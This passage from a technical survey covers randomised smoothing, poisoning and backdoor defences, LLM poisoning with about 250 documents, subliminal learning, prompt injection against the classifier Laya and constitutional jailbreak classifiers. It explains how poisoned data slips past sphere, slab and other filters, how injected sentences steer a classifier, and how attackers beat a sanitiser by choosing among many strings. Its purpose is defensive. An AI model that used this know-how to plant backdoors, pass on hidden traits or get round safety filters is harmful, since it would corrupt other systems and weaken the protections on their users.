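The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the label is correct. If C labels 90% of the noisy copies of an unaltered stop sign "speed limit", the system certifies "speed limit" with a radius of 0.64. As with any definition based on distance, a large enough radius may include images whose correct label is different.

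Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker can sometimes force a rejection from inside the radius. In the example, a change of 0.6 could reduce the share for "stop" to 53%. "Stop" would still win with unlimited copies, but 100 copies are too few to establish such a small lead, so the system would probably return ⊥.

### Classifier calls and lost accuracy

Cohen and colleagues certified one ImageNet photograph by running the classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of it, which took 110 seconds. Labelling a photograph by a vote over 100 noisy copies, without computing its certified radius, took 0.15 seconds. A company could therefore certify a set of test images in advance and use the 100-copy vote once the classifier is deployed.

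The system rejects more inputs when it uses fewer copies. With σ = 0.25, it rejected 12% of ordinary ImageNet photographs when it used 100 copies, 4% when it used 1,000 and 1% when it used 10,000. A service that receives 1,000,000 inputs a day and uses 100 copies of each would make 100 million classifier calls and reject about 120,000 inputs daily.

Adding a diffusion model makes smoothing slower. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports 3.0 minutes per ImageNet photograph for smoothing alone and 25.6 minutes for smoothing with diffusion denoising.

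The noise also lowers accuracy when there is no attack. The classifier that Carlini and colleagues used labels 88.6% of ImageNet photographs correctly by itself. Wrapped, and with 10,000 copies of each photograph, it scored as follows:

| Noise σ | Accuracy without an attack | Certified at radius 0.5 | Certified at radius 1.0 | Certified at radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% |
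| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 29.5% |

The zeros come from the limit on sampling, since even a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies certifies a radius of only about 3.2σ, or 0.8 when σ is 0.25. A larger radius requires more noise, which causes more mistakes on honest inputs. At σ = 1.0, the wrapper would cause about 286,000 extra errors or rejections per million inputs.

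### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still use this method as a benchmark for unmodified classifiers. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports that the method reached certified accuracy of 64.4% at radius 0.5 and 52.4% at radius 1.0 on ImageNet, with σ = 0.5 and 10,000 copies. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reports 62% and 54% with a smaller classifier, but only 100 photographs were certified, so either figure could easily be off by five points. Both papers' results at radius 0.5 are below the 71.1% from 2022.

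Hedayatnia and colleagues got more out of changing the classifier. They point out that the denoised image differs from the original by

σ × (the noise added − the noise that the denoiser estimated),

so C still receives images unlike those it learned from, especially when σ is large. They searched for noise that made the denoised images particularly misleading and trained C on the results. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 62% to 74%, and accuracy without an attack rose from 73% to 79%. Training on images with ordinary random noise gave 68% and 76%. Leaving C unchanged therefore has a price, which a company has to weigh against the trouble that retraining causes for other software.

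Sun and colleagues tried to reduce the trade-off in the table by choosing σ separately for each image. One network sets σ, and the system then takes a vote of C's labels on copies with that much noise. The guarantee requires σ to stay the same for nearby images, so the system smooths the first network too and reports the smaller of the two radii. On CIFAR-10, with 10,000 copies, certification took 22.6 seconds per image on one graphics card, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

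The benefit for an unmodified ImageNet classifier was small. At radius 0.5, the new method certified 54.6% of photographs, almost ten percentage points fewer than a fixed σ of 0.5, and it also certified fewer at radii 1.0 and 1.5. At radius 2.0 it certified 15.6%, while the fixed level certified none. Its better results came after the researchers fine-tuned C.

Other researchers are trying to reduce the number of calls. According to *RRISE* (2026), repeated sampling still makes these certificates hard to use when answers must be fast, though some methods save time by using fewer copies for easy inputs. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes certificates that need less computation and have a "marginal" guarantee, which holds on average over inputs instead of for each input.

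### Text and tables of data

Gaussian noise can't be added directly to words, but a system can randomly hide words instead. Suppose it makes many copies of an email, keeping each word with a probability of 10%, and C labels 80% of the copies "spam". If an attacker replaces three words, the chance that a copy contains at least one of them is 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%. The other copies are the same as before the attack, so "spam" keeps at least 53% of the vote and still wins. However, C has to recognise spam from about a tenth of the words.

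*CluCERT* (2025) replaces some words with others of similar meaning, which leaves more text for the classifier to use. *AdaptDel* (2025) deletes words at a rate that varies with the text, so long texts become much shorter and take less computation to classify. Its radius is measured in edits, and its tests used 1,000 copies to predict a label and 4,000 to certify it.

Tables often mix numbers, such as age, with categories, such as occupation. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) limits both the Euclidean change to the numbers and the count of changed categories. In a test on census records with a linear classifier, its method certified over 30% of records at a numerical radius of 1.9 when the attacker could change no categories, but none beyond a radius of 0.75 when the attacker could change two.

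*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compared certified accuracy with the results of actual attacks on network traffic. The share of attacks that failed was always higher than the certified accuracy, by up to 30 percentage points. This is expected, since certified accuracy is meant to be a lower limit, but the attacks were built on a different model and stronger attacks might narrow the gap. The two figures also cover different records, because the share of failed attacks leaves out records that the classifier got wrong even without an attack.

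## Filtering training data and backdoor triggers

Randomised smoothing starts from a trained classifier. If an attacker poisoned the training data, smoothing may certify the attacker's label. A training-data filter removes suspect examples before the classifier learns from them.

### Voting across slices of time

An early use of the term "data sanitisation" comes from network security. Anomaly detectors learn what normal traffic looks like and flag everything else, so a detector trained on traffic containing an attack may treat that attack as normal. In *Data Sanitization*, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues proposed adding a cleaning phase before training. They developed the idea in *Casting out Demons* (2008), using a method that works with many kinds of detector because it treats the detector as a black box.

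The method cuts a long traffic record into N slices and trains a small detector, or "micro-model", on each. Every micro-model then judges every packet. Write L_{j,i} = 1 if micro-model i finds packet j abnormal, and 0 if not. The packet's score is

score(j) = (1/W) Σ wᵢL_{j,i}, with W = Σ wᵢ.

The weights wᵢ can be equal or can depend on how many packets each micro-model was trained on. The filter removes packets with a score above a threshold V.

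Cretu and colleagues used about 500 hours of traffic and found that slices of three to five hours worked well. Five-hour slices produce 100 micro-models. A worm that spreads for 20 hours contaminates about four of them, and the other 96 still classify it as abnormal. Its score is 0.96, so the filter removes it.

This relies on each attack being short. If an attacker keeps sending the same packets through 60 of the 100 slices, their score is only 0.40, too low for a threshold of 0.5 to remove them. Cretu and colleagues therefore have several sites exchange models of the traffic they rejected. Packets that look normal at one site but match another site's rejected traffic are inspected more closely. To avoid this inspection, an attacker has to blend into the normal traffic of every site.

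They report that cleaning raised the average detection rate fivefold. The filter also discards rare but harmless traffic, such as the random strings in web cookies. This is intentional because such strings don't help characterize normal traffic, but in other kinds of data the rare examples may be the most important for training a classifier.

### Rejecting examples that lower accuracy

A filter can also judge a training example by what it does to the classifier. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* showed that an attacker with access to 1% of the training messages could make the spam filter SpamBayes useless. It proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. The developer starts from a set S of trusted emails, trains once with a new email z and once without it, and computes something like

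impact(z) = accuracy after training on S − accuracy after training on S and z.

If the impact is large, the developer leaves z out. This stopped some of the attacks in the paper.

RONI tests emails one at a time, which an attacker can exploit. If it rejects only emails that lower accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points, an attacker could send 200 emails that each lower accuracy by 0.05 points. All 200 would pass, and if their effects added up, accuracy would fall by ten points. An attack that makes the classifier block one particular message may also pass, because it hardly affects accuracy on other messages.

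The method needs trusted data and a separate round of training for every candidate. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, point out that a developer with plenty of trusted data could train on that alone. They leave open whether a small trusted set is enough to stop attackers without rejecting good examples that are unlike it.

### Sphere and slab rules

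Most training-data filters avoid retraining and look at where an example lies. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, describe such a filter by its feasible set F, the set of labelled examples that it allows. If D is the clean data and P the poisoned data, the developer chooses the model θ that minimises

Σ ℓ(θ; x, y) over all examples (x, y) in D ∪ P that also lie in F,

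where the loss ℓ measures how badly the model fits an example.

They study two rules for a classifier with two classes. Let μ_y be the centroid, or average, of the examples with label y, and μ_{−y} the centroid of the other class. The sphere rule allows examples close to their own centroid:

‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y.

The slab rule looks only at the direction from one centroid to the other, and limits how far an example may lie from its own centroid in that direction:

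|⟨x − μ_y, μ_y − μ_{−y}⟩| ≤ s_y.

The angle brackets mean the dot product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results.

Suppose a spam classifier uses two numbers per email. x₁ measures how much sales language the email contains, and x₂ measures its length compared with the average, which is unrelated to whether it is spam. The spam centroid is (2, 0), the legitimate centroid is (−2, 0), and the classifier labels an email as spam when x₁ > 0. Both classes use r = 3 and s = 10.

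If an attacker labels a typical legitimate email at (−2, 0) as spam, the sphere rule rejects it because it lies 4 from the spam centroid. A "spam" email at (−0.8, 0) passes the sphere rule, but the slab rule rejects it because its slab value is 2.8 × 4 = 11.2. A "spam" email at (−0.4, 1.7) passes both rules, because its distance from the spam centroid is √(2.4² + 1.7²) ≈ 2.94 and its slab value is 2.4 × 4 = 9.6.

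This email lies on the legitimate side of the old boundary. If the attacker adds enough copies, the classifier may fit them by tilting its boundary, for example by labeling emails as spam when x₁ + 0.5x₂ > 0. A legitimate email at (−0.5, 1.2) then scores 0.1, and the classifier blocks it because it is long.

### Bounding the damage

Steinhardt and colleagues found a way to limit the harm from every attack that a given filter allows. For any fixed model θ, the attacker can do no better than put all the poison at the single allowed point that θ fits worst. If the poison amounts to a fraction ε of the n clean examples, the worst possible training loss is therefore at most

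(1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; x, y) over the clean data + ε × (the largest ℓ(θ; x, y) for any point in F).

Every θ gives a valid limit, so the method searches for the θ that gives the lowest one. The points found during the search also make a good attack. Treating the result as a limit on test loss assumes that the clean training data resembles the test data and that the filter removes little of importance from it. It also requires a loss without misleading local minima, which rules out neural networks.

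They first gave the filter the true centroids, which no real developer knows. For linear classifiers on two image collections, MNIST-1-7 (handwritten ones and sevens) and Dogfish (dogs and fish), none of the attacks they tried pushed test error above 4%, even with 30% poison. On IMDB, a collection of positive and negative film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews have 89,527 word features, many of them irrelevant, and the classes overlap more. An attacker can therefore move in thousands of directions like email length without leaving the feasible set.

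### Moving the filter's own limits

A real filter has to estimate the centroids from data that may include the poison. Suppose the attacker adds k poisoned examples for each genuine example in a class, all at the same point p. The estimated centroid moves from μ to

μ̂ = (μ + kp)/(1 + k), so p − μ̂ = (p − μ)/(1 + k).

The sphere rule sees the smaller distance. The poison can therefore lie up to (1 + k)r from the true centroid.

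In the email example, suppose the two classes are equally large and the attacker adds 30% poison, all labelled "spam". Then k = 0.6 and the permitted distance grows from 3 to 4.8, so the attacker can put the poison at (−2, 0), exactly on the legitimate centroid. This moves the estimated spam centroid to (0.5, 0), only 2.5 from the poison. The slab value falls to 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25, below the limit of 10, so a point that failed before now passes both rules.

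Steinhardt and colleagues found the same weakness on real data. In their attack on MNIST-1-7, the poison moved a centroid sideways, turning the direction the slab rule checks. With 30% poison, the error rose from 1% to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish. With 5% poison or less, their limits still showed that both datasets were resilient. In the email example, 3% poison gives k = 0.06, which extends the sphere only from 3 to 3.18.

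### Five filters and 3% poison

Koh and colleagues tested whether an attacker with only 3% poisoned data could defeat a wider range of filters. Each of the five filters removed the most suspicious 5% of each class. They counted an attack as successful only if it raised the classifier's error against all five.

| Filter | Removes examples that | How the poison passes |
|---|---|---|
| L2 (the sphere rule) | lie far from their class centroid | The attacker keeps it inside the limit |
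| Slab | lie far from it along the line between centroids | The attacker keeps it inside the limit |
| Loss | a model trained on all the data fits badly | A cluster gives the model a reason to fit it |
| SVD | do not fit the main patterns in the data | A cluster can become one of the main patterns |
| k-NN | lie far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | The poisoned points are one another's neighbours |

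Koh and colleagues proved that clustering the poison does not weaken an attack on common linear classifiers with two classes, even though several copies of one email give a model less information than several different emails. Under mild conditions on the filter, an attacker who can produce a given model with many different points can also produce it with copies of just two, one in each class. A developer could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can evade this by adding a little random variation to each copy.

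To choose the points, the attacker looks for positions within the L2 and slab limits that raise the error most. This is slow because each candidate requires finding out what model the developer would learn from it. A faster method picks the bad model in advance. The attacker trains a "decoy" model θ′ on clean data plus mislabelled examples, then looks for poison that would make training end at θ′. Leaving aside a term that keeps the model's weights small, training ends where the pulls of all the examples balance:

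Σ ∇ℓ(θ′; x, y) over clean examples + Σ ∇ℓ(θ′; x, y) over poisoned examples = 0.

The attacker already knows the sum over the clean data, so only the poisoned data has to change. The decoy method took 27 seconds to reach 17% error on the Enron email dataset, while the direct search took 286 minutes.

The table gives the highest error that any of their attacks achieved with 3% poison.

| Data | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison |
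|---|---|---|
| Enron emails, spam or legitimate | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB reviews, positive or negative | 12% | 29% |
| MNIST, all ten digits | 7.5% | 13.7% |
| Dogfish | 1% | 8% |
| MNIST-1-7 | 0.7% | No appreciable change |

On IMDB, the attacker added 750 reviews to the 25,000 training reviews, and the classifier then mislabelled about 4,300 more of the 25,000 test reviews. The filter removed roughly 1,300 reviews, but most of them were legitimate.

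The attacker in these tests had the advantage of knowing the clean training data, the test data and the training method. When the developer used a different training algorithm or loss function than the attacker expected, the loss filter significantly reduced the damage, but the other filters did not. The poisoned emails were lists of word counts that need not form sentences, so a person reading them might notice. The attacks work on linear classifiers, but there is no evidence yet that they transfer to neural networks.

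Koh and colleagues doubt that a better outlier detector would solve the problem, because even if the defender had a perfect model of the clean data, an attacker could skew the data's statistics with points that each look plausible. They see more promise in training methods with provable limits on the damage from poisoning. If a developer could directly minimise the number of mistakes, 3% poison could add only about 3 percentage points of error on the training data. Ordinary loss functions give an example more weight the worse the model fits it, and attackers exploit that.

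### Catching a trigger at the time of use

A backdoor attack leaves accuracy on ordinary inputs unchanged, so neither a test set nor RONI is likely to reveal the poisoned training data. A filter can still look for the trigger in later inputs.

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends the incoming image with many clean ones and runs C on every blend. For an ordinary photograph the answers should vary, because each blend shows a different mixture. If the image contains a strong trigger, C may keep giving the attacker's label. Let pₙᵢ be the probability that C gives label i on blend n of N. The filter computes the average entropy,

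H = −(1/N) Σ pₙᵢ log₂ pₙᵢ, summed over all blends and labels,

and rejects the image if H is too low. With ten labels, H is 0 if C is certain every time and about 3.3 if it is always guessing.

*Model Agnostic Defence against Backdoor Attacks in Machine Learning* (Udeshi, Peng and colleagues, 2019) describes NEO, which tries to find the backdoor trigger in an image. NEO covers small areas of the image with the image's main colour and checks whether the label changes. If it does, NEO pastes the original contents of that area into other images. If their labels also change, NEO treats the area as a trigger and passes the first image on with that area covered.

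*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2020) uses the classifier's internals to find the region of the image that contributed most to the prediction. It then removes that region and fills the gap with an image generator.

| Filter | What it does | Access to C |
|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Rejects the image | Queries that return probabilities |
| NEO | Covers the trigger | Queries that return labels |
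| Februus | Cuts out the trigger and repaints | Activations and gradients |

STRIP, NEO and Februus all leave the classifier C unchanged, and STRIP and NEO can protect a classifier that a company rents. But all three depend on what the trigger looks like. If the trigger is a faint pattern spread over the whole picture, NEO and Februus have no small area to remove. STRIP can miss a trigger that works only on stop signs, because blending in other pictures may stop the trigger from working.

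### Backdoor or ordinary feature

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that these difficulties are more fundamental, because nothing in the data itself distinguishes a trigger from an ordinary feature.

In one experiment, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet's training images without changing the labels, which remained correct. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the trained classifier more likely to predict "cat". The hats are a backdoor trigger by the usual definition, but the same pictures could have come from someone who photographed cats wearing hats with no intent to attack the classifier.

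An attacker may not need to tamper with the training data to have a working trigger. Adding a small tennis ball to a picture can change its label to "tennis ball", which is one of ImageNet's classes. Khaddaj and colleagues also cite work on CIFAR-10 in which adding antlers to pictures made classifiers more likely to label them "deer". A filter like NEO, which looks for a small area that gives other pictures the same label when copied into them, could therefore cover a genuine tennis ball.

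If the legitimate hats and the attacker's hats have the same distribution, the total variation limit applies, and no filter that sees only the dataset can tell them apart. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every backdoor filter relies on some assumption about the data or the attack, whether or not its designers state it.

### Assumptions that make detection possible

Some filters assume that poisoned examples produce different activations in the classifier than clean examples do. These filters work against many attacks, but an attacker who knows about them can make the two sets of activations overlap. Other filters assume that the trigger is small or has a certain shape, which may not be true of a trigger such as a hat.

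Another approach assumes that training on poisoned examples does not help the classifier with clean ones. This is plausible when the attacker mislabels pictures, but it fails when the attacker adds the trigger only to pictures that already belong to the target class, because a correctly labelled picture of a cat still helps the classifier recognize cats.

A fourth assumption is that patterns common enough in the clean data to outnumber the poison are sufficient for good accuracy. The developer can then divide the training examples into separate groups, train a classifier on each and have the classifiers vote. Each poisoned example affects only one group, so it changes at most one vote. If "stop" beats "speed limit" by 70 votes to 30, up to 19 poisoned examples can't reverse the result, whatever they contain. This method resembles Cretu and colleagues' micro-models, but it comes with a guarantee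 and doesn't need to identify the poison. However, many useful patterns in real datasets appear in only a few examples, and dividing the data makes them hard to learn. Khaddaj and colleagues say that such methods can guarantee resistance to only a small number of poisoned examples without losing much accuracy.

They propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be how firmly the classifier gives the training label to examples with some feature when exactly k training examples have that feature. The feature's strength is

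s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the effect of adding one more example. A working backdoor does nothing with no poisoned examples and a lot with all of them, so g has to rise steeply somewhere. If some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and the filter would have no reason to prefer the weaker one.

To find the strongest feature without knowing what it is, the researchers trained 100,000 small classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10 and used the results to estimate how much each training image affects the classification of every other. Poisoned images should strongly support one another, so they searched for groups of images that did. They then removed the 10% of images that appeared most often in these groups (20% in one test) and trained a new classifier on the rest.

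The table shows accuracy on test images that all contain the trigger. Spectral Signatures looks for unusual activations, and ISPL assumes that training on poisoned data does not improve performance on clean images.

| Poison | No filter | Spectral Signatures | ISPL | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5%, mislabelled | 19.9% | 31.0% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| 5%, mislabelled | 12.9% | 13.6% | 85.8% | 83.1% |
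| 10%, correctly labelled | 52.1% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

ISPL did slightly better on mislabelled poison, where its assumption holds, but much worse in the last row, where that assumption fails. The strongest-feature filter worked in all eight of the researchers' tests but lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

Its assumption also failed at first in the test with 5% mislabelled poison. Half the dataset contained enough poisoned images for the backdoor to work fully, so adding one more changed nothing. The measured strength was near zero until the researchers used random samples of 30%. A developer who doesn't know the amount of poison would have to try several sample sizes. On clean data, the filter would still remove its 10%, which might include the only examples of a rare breed of dog, because those also have a strong effect on one another.

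### A fixed number of documents

These tests measure the attacker's poisoned data as a share of the training data. Khaddaj and colleagues cited an attack on web-scale datasets that needed only about 100 examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that for language models the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, although the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

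For the largest model, the poisoned documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text. The voting guarantee is no help at this scale. The winning answer needs a lead of more than 500 votes to withstand 250 poisoned documents, so the developer would have to train over 500 language models.

An outlier filter can remove poisoned documents only if they look unusual. Gibberish probably does, and an ordinary check for text quality might catch it, but a backdoor that teaches a model to label certain job applications "interview" could use fluent text. An attacker must plant 250/(1 − T) poisoned documents to get 250 past a filter that catches a share T of them. That is 2,500 documents if the filter catches 90%, and 25,000 if it catches 99%. False alarms matter less here than for a filter on users' inputs, because losing 1% of a huge collection of web pages does little harm. The developer can therefore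 set a strict threshold.

Some newer work looks for the trigger after training. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that backdoored language models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. It gets a model to reproduce some of that text, then tests pieces of it for the unusual outputs and attention patterns that a trigger causes. Measuring attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate words to one another, requires access to the model's internals. A developer who recovers a trigger could add it to a denylist for incoming text, but an exact match would miss altered versions of the trigger, which may also activate the backdoor.

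### Traits without forbidden content

Filtering by content can work well when the harm lies in what the documents say. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed documents on hazardous biology before training language models. The models then resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training meant to teach them the subject, although they could still use such information when it was in the prompt.

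*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where the training data contains nothing such a filter could detect. The researchers instructed a "teacher" language model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers, then trained a "student" on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before this training. Harmful tendencies passed from teacher to student in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

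The effect depended on the teacher and the student starting from the same model, which a short calculation helps to explain. Suppose both start with parameters θ₀ and the teacher has moved to θ₀ + Δ. For small changes, the teacher's output on any input differs from the student's by JΔ, where the matrix J gives the effect of each parameter on the output. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by ηJᵀJΔ, for some small positive η. The overlap between that step and the teacher's change is

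⟨Δ, ηJᵀJΔ⟩ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore usually moves closer to the teacher, and never moves away, whatever the input is about. If the two models start from different parameters, the calculation does not apply, and in the experiments the trait mostly did not transfer.

An outlier filter is unlikely to help much either, because each list of numbers looks ordinary. Records of where the data came from offer more protection. If they show that a model produced the numbers and shares a starting point with the student, the developer can check that model's behaviour before using its output, or train a student with a different starting point.

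## Filters for text

Text gives an attacker more freedom than photographs or network records do. A hostile message can consist entirely of ordinary words in correct grammar, so checking its characters or vocabulary won't reveal the attack. Whether a message is hostile depends on its context and how the system reading it interprets it. A filter has to stop attacks while still allowing someone to write "Please ignore my previous email" to a colleague, or a security trainer to quote a real attack in order to explain it.

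### Instructions and data

Databases once had much the same problem, and parameterised queries solved it. The program first sends the database a command with gaps in it:

`SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = ? AND itemname = ?`

The database works out the structure of the command before it puts the user's text into the gaps as values. If someone enters the hostile search term from the earlier example, the database looks for an item with that name and finds none, without anyone having to decide whether the term is hostile.

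A language model has no such gaps. Suppose a recruiter's program tells a model to score how well a CV meets the job's requirements, then adds the CV. The model receives both as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates how likely each possible next token is:

p(next token | instruction, CV).

Nothing in this calculation stops a sentence in the CV from acting as an instruction.

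In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned security professionals against thinking of prompt injection as a new form of SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argues that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. Developers can train a model to give their instructions priority, mark which text is data, or try to detect attacks. Microsoft found that marking the data made successful injection harder, but each technique adds a distinction that the model itself does not enforce.

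David C is especially wary of filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword a sentence in endless ways. David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that an unprivileged user can trick into using its special privileges. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises against using them in systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

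A text classifier that can only choose from a fixed list of labels gives an attacker less to exploit, since it can't send an email or run a command. But if it reads the question, the labels and the untrusted text as one sequence, a sentence in the text may still change its answer.

### A sanitiser tested on unseen attacks

In *Antares-Smaug*, a November 2026 preprint from Intel, Khan and Akhil P tested this on Laya, a classifier with publicly available weights. Laya takes a text, a question and a list of options with short descriptions, and returns a probability for each option. For instance, it might judge whether a customer's message is positive, neutral or negative.

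The test used 566 synthetic items and 81 attack conditions, each of which altered every item in a fixed way. Some added a sentence to the text, some changed its characters, and others padded it or tampered with the options. Khan and Akhil P sorted the conditions into families. They could use 18 conditions from the "build" families when designing the defences, and they held out 49 from other families. The remaining 14 were controls meant to show why attacks worked.

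Attacks were counted only on items that Laya had answered correctly before the change. For most attacks, success meant that Laya chose the attacker's option. Character edits and neutral padding had no target option, so they counted as successful if Laya no longer chose the right answer.

New wordings of an injected command succeeded on 59% of items against the released version of Laya, and on 36% against a version that the researchers had trained further on 2,818 examples, 109 of which contained attempts to steer the answer.

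The controls suggest that the attack worked mainly because it named an option. A command that named no option moved the released model to the attacker's choice on only 5% of items, while a sentence denying that the named option was the answer did so on 32%, and a casual mention of the name did so on 40%. An honest customer who happens to use an option's name could therefore cause the same error as an attacker, and a filter that looks for commands would miss it. Denials moved the further-trained version to the named option on only 3% of items.

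Rejecting uncertain answers would not help much. When a new wording of a command succeeded against the further-trained model, the model's median probability for the wrong answer was 0.97.

In the worst case, changes to characters did even more damage, making that model get 72% of its previously right answers wrong, although a reader would have seen nothing unusual. The loss closely tracked the number of tokens in the altered text, probably because the edits broke familiar words into unfamiliar pieces.

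Khan and Akhil P then put a sanitiser in front of Laya. It removed some invisible characters, replaced some look-alike letters, collapsed repeated words and deleted sentences that matched a list of suspicious phrases. They designed it using only the build families and recorded a cryptographic fingerprint of its code before they had any results on the other families, so that any later change would be detectable. They also wrote a second, broader sanitiser with the full list of families in mind. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against the further-trained model.

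| Attack | No filter | Frozen sanitiser | Broader sanitiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added sentences, build families | 22.9% | 6.5% | 10.9% |
| Added sentences, unseen by the frozen sanitiser | 36.8% | 27.0% | 15.5% |
| Character edits, unseen by the frozen sanitiser | 34.9% | 23.7% | 1.5% |
| Padding, unseen by the frozen sanitiser | 21.6% | 21.4% | 26.6% |

The frozen sanitiser cut the sentence attacks it was built from by 72%, but unseen ones by only 27%. Neither sanitiser noticeably lowered accuracy on unaltered text. The broader one nearly eliminated the character edits, much as cleaning up invisible characters did in the earlier studies, but some sentence attacks still got through. Its advantage over the frozen sanitiser depends partly on what its designers knew about the attacks, and a real defender won't have a list of them.

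Another filter renamed the options A, B, C and so on, so that an option's original name in the text would match nothing. It reduced the success rate of unseen sentence attacks to 26.0%, about the same as the frozen sanitiser, without needing a list of phrases. But the success rate of attacks that edited a description or added a decoy option rose from 6.1% to 15.5%, presumably because the model then had to rely on the descriptions alone.

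### Choosing the best of 34 attacks

These averages are for an attacker who uses one fixed string for every item. Khan and Akhil P also calculated the success rate for an attacker who could pick the best of 34 unseen strings for each item. Against the frozen sanitiser, it rose from 18% to 84%. Without any filter it was 87%, so the sanitiser gave almost no protection against this attacker.

Trying just five random strings per item raised the success rate to 49%, and trying ten raised it to 60%. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 63% and 86%, so the strings tended to work on the same items.

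An attacker limited to those strings could achieve at most that 84%, and to do so would need to see Laya's probabilities or otherwise know which string would work. An attacker who used Laya's public weights to search for better strings might do more damage, but Khan and Akhil P did not test that.

Retraining Laya with 761 additional examples containing attacks from the build families worked better than the frozen sanitiser. Unseen sentence attacks succeeded 33% of the time against a control model trained with the same number of unaltered examples, but only 3% of the time against the retrained model. Training on a single family of sentence attacks protected against the others almost as well, so the model seems to have learned something more general than a list of phrases. The success rate of unseen character edits and padding fell only from 25% to 20%.

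The attacker who could choose from 34 strings still succeeded against the retrained model on 58% of items, or 35% when the broader sanitiser filtered the inputs first. A company that leaves this classifier unchanged gives up a lot of protection.

### Checking whether the answer depends on a name

Khan and Akhil P also tried a detector that runs Laya twice, once on the original text and once with every option name deleted. If a message contains a sentence naming "neutral", deleting the word should undo much of the sentence's effect and so shift the probabilities. The detector flags the message if the shift is large.

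The evaluation used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a successful attack scores higher than an unattacked input, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detector scored 0.95 on unseen attacks that added sentences or tampered with the options, but only 0.46 on character edits and neutral padding, which name no option. Laya's own uncertainty scored 0.84 on the second group and 0.69 on the first. A defender could combine the two signals, but this would cause more false alarms.

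False alarms also became more common on new kinds of text. Several detectors set to flag 5% of clean inputs from familiar datasets flagged 8% to 18% of clean inputs from a new set of options and from text in other languages. The name-deletion check had the lowest false-alarm rate, 8%, and caught about two-thirds of successful attacks.

The study is limited because a language model wrote all the texts and labels, although a second model agreed with 94% to 99% of the labels in the test files. All the versions of Laya also share one underlying network. Each attack family contained only a few handwritten examples, and the researchers knew about the unseen families when they designed the frozen sanitiser. They expect the contrast between the defences to carry over to real traffic better than the exact percentages will.

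Other classifiers may also be harder to steer. Khan and Akhil P cite a test of a similar commercial model in which a single injected sentence determined the model's choice in only 1.8% of cases.

### Filters trained on a written policy

A list of phrases cannot cover every wording, so companies that run large language models train classifiers to recognise meaning instead. These companies are mainly concerned with jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to provide help its safeguards should prevent. The attacker in a jailbreak is often the user, whereas a prompt injection may arrive in a document the user has never read.

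Anthropic's system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, starts from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. One about chemical weapons permits explaining school chemistry and listing common medicines, and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. The developers turn the list into a filter as follows:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for every category, both permitted and forbidden.
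2. Programs translate, rephrase and disguise these examples, and generate further attempts to get past a filter.
3. The developers add a collection of harmless requests and train a smaller language model to tell the two kinds apart.

When a new danger appears, the developers can revise the list and generate new training data. The permitted part of the list matters as much as the forbidden part because it teaches the filter which requests on a sensitive subject are acceptable. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a filter developed outside Anthropic with public weights, uses the same idea. Its constitution names legitimate contexts such as journalism and support for victims, and its training data includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones in topic and vocabulary but differ in intent.

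Anthropic's first system had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's answer. The second scored the answer after each token and stopped it if the score became too high. In a test on prompts from human attackers, about 14% succeeded against the model's safety training alone. Adding an input classifier reduced this to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The 14% rate was low probably because many attackers had changed the meaning of a question to get past the filter, so even an unprotected model did not give a harmful answer.

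### What the protection costs

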